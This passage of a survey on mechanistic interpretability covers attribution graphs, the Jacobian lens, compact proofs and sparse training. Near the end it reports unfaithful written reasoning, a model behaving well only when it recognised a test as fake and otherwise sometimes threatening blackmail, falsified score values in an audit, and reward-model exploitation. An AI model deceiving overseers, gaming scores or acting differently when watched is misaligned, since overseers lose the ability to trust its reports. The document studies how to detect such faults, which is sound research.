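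In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They discuss two other responses. Researchers could demand more of an explanation, for example by requiring it to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Or they could accept several explanations, provided that each helps people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but start from different quantities.

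This second response has already come up in a dispute over swaps. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a swap can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and so give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues replied, among other points, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. That is a reasonable defence for steering a network in situations like those already tested, but it is weaker if a builder wants to know what the network will do in a new situation, because explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree there.

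Training may produce a narrower range of mechanisms than these counts suggest. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a task, an architecture and a few constraints, such as a cost on activity, do much to determine which algorithm a network learns. They discuss a version of XOR with a third input that also indicates the answer. When the third input differs clearly between the two answers, a network learns to read it with two neurons. When the difference is slight, the network ignores it and uses four neurons, one for each combination of the other two inputs. The method a network learned can be identified by looking at its individual neurons.

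Whittington and Dorrell are mainly interested in brains, and they describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". Even if they are right, that would not fix the tests, because training could reliably produce a single mechanism that swaps still failed to distinguish from its rivals.

### A map that does the work itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic problem with causal abstraction, which is that its definition doesn't limit how complicated the map between the network and the algorithm can be. They proved that if any map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that does the task, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce each possible answer.

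The reason is roughly that if a layer's activity identifies the input exactly, a complicated enough map can recover that input. The map can then compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and set the layer's activity so that the network gives that answer. The network seems to follow the algorithm, but the map computed the answer. Such a map could make a network that computes *a* + (*b* + *c*) pass every test for (*a* + *b*) + *c*.

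Sutter and colleagues tested whether training would find such maps, which a proof of their existence doesn't guarantee. They used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, swaps gave the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time in untrained models with random weights. The match was also good for the two smallest trained models, though they never learned the task.

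Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, such as the one that combined a neuron with half of another. In the experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their accuracy rose on the whole as the model got better at the task. This suggests that the test measures the model rather than the map. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned some of the task. A linear map can also miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite the circles on which language models place numbers as part of the evidence that models store some information this way.

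They found a better safeguard in an additional experiment, which tested the map on different names from those used to train it. The flexible map failed. It had apparently memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable for their order. A simple map that still matches on new names therefore seems to me fairly good evidence about a mechanism. A perfect score from a powerful map is almost no evidence unless the researchers also show that the same map fails on an untrained network.

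### An explanation that shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard. Researchers who understand a network should be able to use that understanding to prove how accurate it is, with less computation than testing every input would take. The better the explanation, the shorter the proof or the higher the accuracy it guarantees.

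Researchers trained 151 small transformers, with different random starting weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Each had a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in a list whose two largest numbers are 50 and 47, the 47 gets only about a fortieth of the attention that the 50 gets.

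There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, and the longest proof runs the network on all of them. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of what it copies. If the network is right on certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that mix them, so the proof has to consider at most 64³ combinations of numbers, or about 262,000. The shortest proofs use the rest of the explanation, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike.

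Removing a part tests the network with that part's activity set to zero or its average. This kind of proof must instead assume that any unexplained activity takes the most damaging value it could have, so an explanation that leaves out something important gives a poor guarantee.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
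| Use the structure of attention | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, but take the worst case of each term separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how the proof adds up terms that depend on the same number. Suppose one term is 0 for small numbers and 10 for large ones, and another is 10 for small numbers and 0 for large ones, so their sum is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each term separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least 0. Knowing what the second term mainly depends on can give a tighter bound, and here it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

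Gross and colleagues also compared different networks while keeping the length of the proof fixed. The guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the numbers, so the standard reflects how faithful an explanation is, as it should. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use the standard to grade explanations they found by any other method.

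Judging an account by how much it shortens a proof also offers some protection against maps that perform the computation credited to the network, since checking a very complicated map would make the proof longer. Two different accounts might shorten a proof equally, so this test doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. But it gives researchers a reason to prefer one account to another that passes all the same swap tests.

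However, the standard is very hard to meet. In this experiment, the explanation people would naturally give is essentially correct, yet it guaranteed an accuracy of only 70 per cent for networks that were right nearly every time. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because trying every input would have been impractical with longer ones. They already knew the networks' accuracy, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

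The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is structureless noise, the many small errors that no explanation covers. These errors may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone explains why they do. Suppose each layer can at most double any error it receives, and adds up to 0.01 of its own. The proof must then allow for a total error of 0.03 after two layers and about 10 after ten, even if the real error stays tiny. Gross and colleagues met this problem even in one-layer networks. When they approximated several components separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

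Researchers also had to write each of the early proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features trained to reconstruct a network's activity at many layers at once. In the main test, on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful limit on the error within a single layer of a certain type, but none for the whole model. According to the paper, the method isn't yet practical for large models. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might make progress by assuming typical errors instead of the worst possible ones, though the result would be an estimate of the network's accuracy rather than a guarantee.

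## How much of a frontier model's cognition can its builders explain?

In late 2026, the builders of a frontier model can explain some of the steps behind some of its answers and identify some of the concepts it uses. They can't explain any such model completely, or predict which answers they will be able to explain. Worst-case proofs are already difficult for one-layer networks and are far from feasible for frontier models. Researchers instead build an approximate description of the model and test parts of that description by intervening on the model.

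Anthropic has published much of this work, mostly on its own Claude models. The trace of 36 + 59 came from its attribution graphs, which show how a model's features lead to a particular answer.

### How researchers make an attribution graph

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Every layer reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its result to those numbers.

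Because single neurons in the MLP layers seldom stand for one concept, Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for these layers, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, each of which reads the running list at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training adjusts the features to reduce this total:

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

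The first term measures how far the substitute's output is from that of the original MLP layers. The second rises as more features become active, and the researchers set its importance by choosing λ. The features could be as tangled as the neurons they replace if λ were zero, but a very large λ would leave almost no features active, and the substitute would reproduce very little of the original output. In practice, roughly a hundred of the millions of features are active at each position.

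To study one prompt, the researchers run the original model and record which positions each attention layer draws on. They keep these attention patterns fixed in the substitute, and correct each layer by adding the difference between the original's output and the substitute's. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another can be calculated by multiplication.

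Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5. "Dallas" then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to "Texas". If another feature contributes 1 and a correction contributes −0.5, "Texas" receives 2.5 and becomes active if that is above its threshold. The graph shows each contribution as an arrow labeled with its value.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes the parts with little influence on the answer, which usually leaves about a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the full graph explained. People then label each remaining feature by looking at texts that activate it, group similar features and draw a simplified diagram.

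The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, since a substitute can reach the same output in a different way. So the researchers suppress or strengthen the same features in the original and check whether the results match the diagram's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groups before measuring these effects. Their technique guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

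### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state first, or its training text might have mentioned Dallas and Austin together so often that it goes directly from one to the other.

The graph shows both routes. The longer one goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". The word "capital" contributes through "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The shorter one goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

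The interventions gave these results:

| Change to the model's features | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and left "say a capital" largely unaffected, as the diagram predicts. In the last test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a run in which the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as swapping a partial sum in a small network. Neither the Dallas in the prompt nor the direct route to Austin would produce "Sacramento", so the result is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but the researchers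 had to add the new features more strongly.

A mechanism traced on one prompt may be peculiar to that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues checked for this by asking the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active in all three cases. They could change the operation, the word or the language separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time, although they had to add the synonym features at six times their normal strength.

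### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, so it could write most of a line of verse without a plan, then look for a rhyming word at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find it working this way.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's most likely continuation of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

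When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

The planned word also affects the words before it. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". This is evidence that the model was writing towards "rabbit", not just predicting it as a likely ending. When the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. For example, a line about moonlight that originally ended in "night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

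Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. This may be because the model doesn't always plan, or because the transcoder had no features for the other planned words, and the graphs can't be used to tell which.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate, based on their own judgement, that they succeeded on about a quarter of prompts. They chose their published examples from these successes. Even for these examples, they think they have described only a small fraction of the mechanism.

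One reason is that the substitute is a fairly poor copy until the researchers correct it. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model, using cases where the model predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the substitute predicted the same next word as the model half the time. The corrections close the gap, but nobody can interpret them, and they appear in the graph as sources of activity with no causes of their own. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, Claude refused, but nearly everything the graph showed for the disguised words was correction, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

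The graphs also don't explain why each attention layer draws on particular positions; they take this as given. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, and option B is 1945. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because a feature marks B as the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which is the more important part to explain. In the test with opposites, the graph missed an important step from "opposite" to "large" because that step also went through attention.

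The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter just as much as active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. If the model invents a fact about someone whose name it recognises, it does so partly because these features are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up Michael Batkin, but they first had to guess that this comparison would be useful.

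Finally, the substitute can produce the right answer through different steps from the original model. When a per-layer version of the substitute was given a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and asked for Copenhagen's country, a chain of "Copenhagen" features passed activity from layer to layer. The cross-layer version merged that chain into a single early step. The merged graph is much easier to read, but it hides any interaction in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforce each other across several layers of the real model. Ameisen and colleagues measured how far the computations differ in general by making the same small change in the original and in the corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), but they became less similar over further layers.

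A graph is most trustworthy for the few steps someone has tested directly. A builder can't tell from it what the model would do on a very different prompt.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues began with a narrower question. They looked for internal patterns that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it ever does. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

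Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a slight change in the model's activity at one layer affects what it goes on to write. Suppose that strengthening a pattern by one unit raises the score of the word "spider" by 3 in one text, by 0 in a second and by 1.5 in a third. The average effect is 1.5. The researchers take such averages over a thousand texts and over all later positions in each:

*J*ₗ = average of (change in final activity ÷ small change in activity at layer *l*)

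The average captures a general readiness to say "spider" rather than an effect that depends on one text. Applying *J*ₗ to the model's current activity, and then the model's last step to the result, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the readout for layer *l*.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. It wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the readout contained "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

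The researchers call the collection of these patterns the J-space. At any layer it accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, but some abilities depend heavily on it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered 8, and the readout showed "spider" before the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the model gave in response to four separate prompts. All four answers must have drawn on the same representation of the country, because the researchers made the same swap each time.

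To test whether the J-space is special, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped its choice for another item in three ways, keeping the overall size of the change the same, and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
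| The J-space patterns for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space part of the model's full representation of each concept | 59% |
| The rest of that representation | 5% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in a typical concept's representation. The rest had an effect of 5 per cent, which fell to zero when the researchers also stopped it from influencing the J-space at later layers.

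Other abilities hardly depend on the J-space. When the researchers removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on problems with several steps dropped almost to zero. When they swapped the "Spanish" pattern for the "French" one while the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked.

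Gurnee and colleagues compare this division to global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. They say the resemblance is partial and take no position on whether Claude has experiences. At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, assess the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They see several close parallels, but note that the brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, which the model largely lacks, and that information enters the human workspace suddenly and completely. Anthropic later found something similar to this sudden entry when the evidence was ambiguous, though Dehaene and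 Naccache still consider the question open. According to the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

The more important limit for a builder is that the lens identifies concepts without explaining the steps between them. It shows "spider" and later "8", but not how the model got from one to the other. It also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly meaningless in the first third of the model. The method picks out patterns by their effect on the model's words, so they were likely to affect what the model reports, but their role in silent reasoning is surprising.

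### Concepts in their places

A list of active concepts isn't enough to explain how a model understands a sentence, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same concepts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ask how a network might store which word goes where.

They test a proposal from 1990. Each item, or filler, has a list of numbers that stands for it, and so does each position, or role. The network multiplies every number for the filler by every number for its role, then adds up the results for all the pairs. Suppose the letters A and C have the values 1 and 3, first place is [1, 0] and second place is [0, 1]:

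CA = 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]

AC = 1 × [1, 0] + 3 × [0, 1] = [1, 3]

Without the roles, both would come to 4. In general, the proposed representation is

*W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

where *f* is a filler, *r* is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and *W* and *b* stretch, turn and shift the result. That last step is why a network's numbers can follow this pattern without looking like it.

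Training finds the values in this formula that best match the network's real activity. The researchers then replace the real activity with the formula's output and check whether the network still behaves correctly. A formula this simple can easily fail. In small networks that reversed lists of letters, the formula worked when each role gave a letter's position from both ends, but did badly when the role gave only the position from the left. Having more roles didn't guarantee success, since a scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the two-ended scheme with 21.

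McCoy and colleagues found this kind of structure in seven language models. They studied one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in much more detail, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. When they replaced the model's activity for the changing part of each prompt at every layer, its accuracy stayed close to normal on all six tasks. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

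The formula also let the researchers edit one part of a representation. For −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. If they subtract the formula's contribution for "3 in that position" and add the one for 8, the answer should become −34. This kind of edit worked 97.8 per cent of the time. They could also move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model then treated the economists as the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

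These results are impressive, but the researchers supplied an important part of the description by writing a procedure for each task that assigns roles. In the programming task, one role is "second letter in the list that is the value of the variable *x*". Working out which letter has that role is a good part of understanding the program, and the model has to do it without help. The formula therefore describes how the model stores the result but not how it computes it. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow.

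The original network also still produces the answer from the replaced activity. The experiment shows only that the numbers and their places are available in this form when GPT-OSS multiplies 3 by −4, not how it multiplies them. The formula isn't unique either, since several other proposals for storing structure are special cases of it. The prompts followed fixed templates, so the researchers knew in advance which roles to look for.

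### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier to read than a graph of features. But the text is output, so it can leave out steps or describe steps that the model didn't take. In another case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the prompt suggested an answer to a calculation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from that answer to choose an intermediate value that would lead to it. Its written reasoning presented the value as something it had calculated. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability, or how well people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

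### Will a full explanation arrive?

In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic was aiming for a point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he envisioned to a brain scan that would look for many kinds of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He thought such a tool was likely within five to ten years, but worried that extremely capable AI might come as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be about 3 per cent.

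As of October 2026, the published evidence falls short of that goal, though it includes some striking cases. In a test scenario that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the model behaved well, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it was still reading. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which matters to anyone who relies on such tests. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed false values into a file of scores, but anyone following the model's actions could also have seen it edit the file.

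Cases like these show that the tools can find a problem, but the goal requires knowing how many problems they miss. Suppose a builder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and uses a test that finds such faults a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 0.15/0.95, or about 16 per cent. With a test that finds nine faults in ten, it would fall to about 2 per cent. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues thought their own method would very likely miss the computation that mattered for safety, and that a clean result should therefore reassure people only slightly.

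Difficulties of this kind have led Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In March 2025, the team reported that features from sparse autoencoders, relatives of the transcoder, were worse at recognising harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late that year, describes the new approach. The team now starts from a specific safety problem, tries the simplest method first, even if that means just reading the model's reasoning or changing the prompt, and judges progress by results on a measurable task. Earlier in 2025, Nanda had argued that no method, including interpretability, was likely to detect deceptive AI with high reliability, and that builders should combine several imperfect ones.

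Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict storms by following molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress what a large model does into an account a person can grasp, and they regard years of disappointing results as a sign that the basic assumption is wrong. They prefer to work from the top down, by studying how patterns across a whole network relate to its behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop one such approach, representation engineering, in 2023.

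One answer, from Amodei's essay, is that interpretability can be useful even if nobody ever explains a whole model, because each advance lets researchers diagnose a few more problems. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that a real understanding of a mechanism is more likely to remain valid in new situations than a method that merely works on today's test, and that researchers have been finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

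The comparison with the weather is fair, but it supports both sides. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because pressure and temperature summarise them well, but people had to discover that. The 2026 results suggest that some similar summaries exist for language models. McCoy and colleagues described much of GPT-OSS's activity on six tasks without referring to individual neurons, and the Jacobian lens starts from the model's words, as a top-down researcher would want. The weakness in Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is that they treat the lack of a complete explanation from individual parts as a reason to doubt partial explanations at a higher level, which some mechanistic researchers now pursue too.

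Their doubts are harder to dismiss for faults that nobody has anticipated. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for poems that end with an extra rhyme about the poem itself. The model added these rhymes although its training had never directly rewarded them. Suppressing the features for these flaws cut the model's chance of beginning such a rhyme from about 48 per cent to about 12. Training had also directly taught the model to recommend chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, but when it did so, most of the influence towards "chocolate" came through features for ordinary recipes. Someone who didn't already know about the habit could easily have mistaken those features for harmless knowledge of cooking.

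Anthropic has also tried exercises in which one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some made good use of interpretability tools. The 2027 goal currently lacks a count of the problems that interpretability finds and other methods miss. Repeating the exercise with many kinds of fault, and with teams that do and don't have the tools, would provide one.

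## Can training be made to produce mechanisms that people can read?

The tools for explaining frontier models are applied to finished networks that were not trained to be easy to read. Builders can also change how they search for a mechanism in the first place. They might allow only networks with few connections, control what the model learns from each example, or search for programs instead of weights. Nobody writes the mechanism by hand in any of these cases, but the builders have some control over its form.

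### Forcing most weights to zero

A neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a computation involves too many connections for a person to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers, trained at OpenAI, that have very few connections.

After each step of gradient descent, the researchers kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. For example, if they were keeping two weights out of 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, they would keep 0.9 and −0.7. They kept every weight at first, then fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

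The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and ran another search, called pruning, to find the smallest set of model parts that could do each task with low error. Pruning removes a part by fixing its activity at its average.

One task involves quotation marks. A Python string can open with a single or a double quotation mark, and it must close with the same kind. The model does this in two steps:

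- At the opening mark, an early layer produces two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal from there. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

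The whole circuit has 9 connections and 12 nodes, each of which carries one number. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have understood the circuit without knowing which task to look for.

On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

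Another circuit led to a prediction about when the model would fail. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so it should wrongly write just one. Gao and colleagues found that the real model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so studying a sparse model revealed a fault in ordinary ones.

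### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If training a dense model cost $100 million, an equally capable sparse one would cost at least $10 billion.

Much of the problem is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the surviving weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100, a common chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. They expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and they think training a frontier model this way is infeasible.

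Making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both counts, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey, still lists this limit and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

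Gao and colleagues therefore suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

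### Are the small circuits real?

Pruning searches for a circuit that does the task, and the circuit it finds may work differently from the model. Drori (2026) repeated the work on ordinary English in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Again, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, though less consistently on one of the three tasks.

In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the pronoun that matches the gender of the first name, or the one opposite to the gender of the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time on such sentences, so it can't have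 relied on the opposite-gender rule. But many of the pruned circuits used that rule and got nearly all of these sentences wrong.

Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task, which was to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for a similar task with real pronouns. Pruning had evidently created an ability that the original model didn't have.

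Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He set removed parts to zero instead of their average value, which made the circuits smaller and, he suspects, less faithful. His results mean that a small circuit needs the same tests as any other explanation. They don't show that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong, since Gao and colleagues checked their interpretation of it by hand.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and noted where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". On new text, they set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applied. If zeroing the weight everywhere raised the error by 0.004, a good rule had to recover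 at least 0.003 of that, and the opposite rule no more than 0.001.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable rule describing when they matter. The rules also don't describe what a weight contributes.

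Another option, which may take less compute, is to restrict neuron activity instead of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50 per cent for chance. The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. The result is encouraging, although children's stories are much simpler than the material frontier models handle.

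### Building predictions from named concepts

The start-up Guide Labs has built a much larger model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion weights. Its designers left the connections unrestricted but required the model to express its predictions in terms of concepts, many of which people can name.

In *Interpretable Intelligence*, a company essay revised in March 2026, the company's chief executive, Adebayo (2024), argues that ordinary training does not constrain how a model organises what it has learned, so tools that explain the model afterwards have no firm basis. In one experiment, 15 methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still gave plausible results after the network's last layer was randomised.

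Guide Labs first built an automatic system to label training text with concepts. Steerling then learned about 33,000 concepts with the help of these labels and about 100,000 more without them. A residual part handles whatever the concepts miss, and each prediction combines the contributions of all three. In an example with invented numbers, the word "landlord" gets 2.0 points from a concept for tenancy law, 0.7 from an unlabelled concept and 0.3 from the residual. A user can see these contributions, and can lower the score from 3.0 to 1.0 by switching off tenancy law.

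The company reports that:

- Steerling, which it trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs about as well as models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data.
- Suppressing certain concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80 to 29 per cent, a larger improvement than it got by retraining the model on 10,000 examples.
- The concepts that formed without labels include one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages.

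These are all Guide Labs's own results, though it has published the weights so that others can check them. Adebayo presents them as evidence that readability need not reduce capability. But the essay doesn't compare Steerling with an ordinary model of the same size and training data, which would measure any loss of capability.

The breakdown also explains only part of the mechanism, because it shows which concepts favoured a word but not how the model determined that those concepts applied. If Steerling completed 36 + 59 with 95, a large contribution from a concept called "addition" wouldn't show whether it had carried the 1. The explanation is also much less informative if most of the score comes from the residual, which has no named concepts, and the essay doesn't say how large the residual's share usually is.

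### Choosing what an update teaches

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes intervening in training as it happens. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, calls this "intentional design". He stresses that Goodfire doesn't want to write networks by hand, and he considers the plan compatible with Sutton's Bitter Lesson. He is interested in the middle ground between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and knowing how to write the program oneself.

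His example is a text that solves simple mathematics problems in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. A builder might want only the improvement in mathematics.

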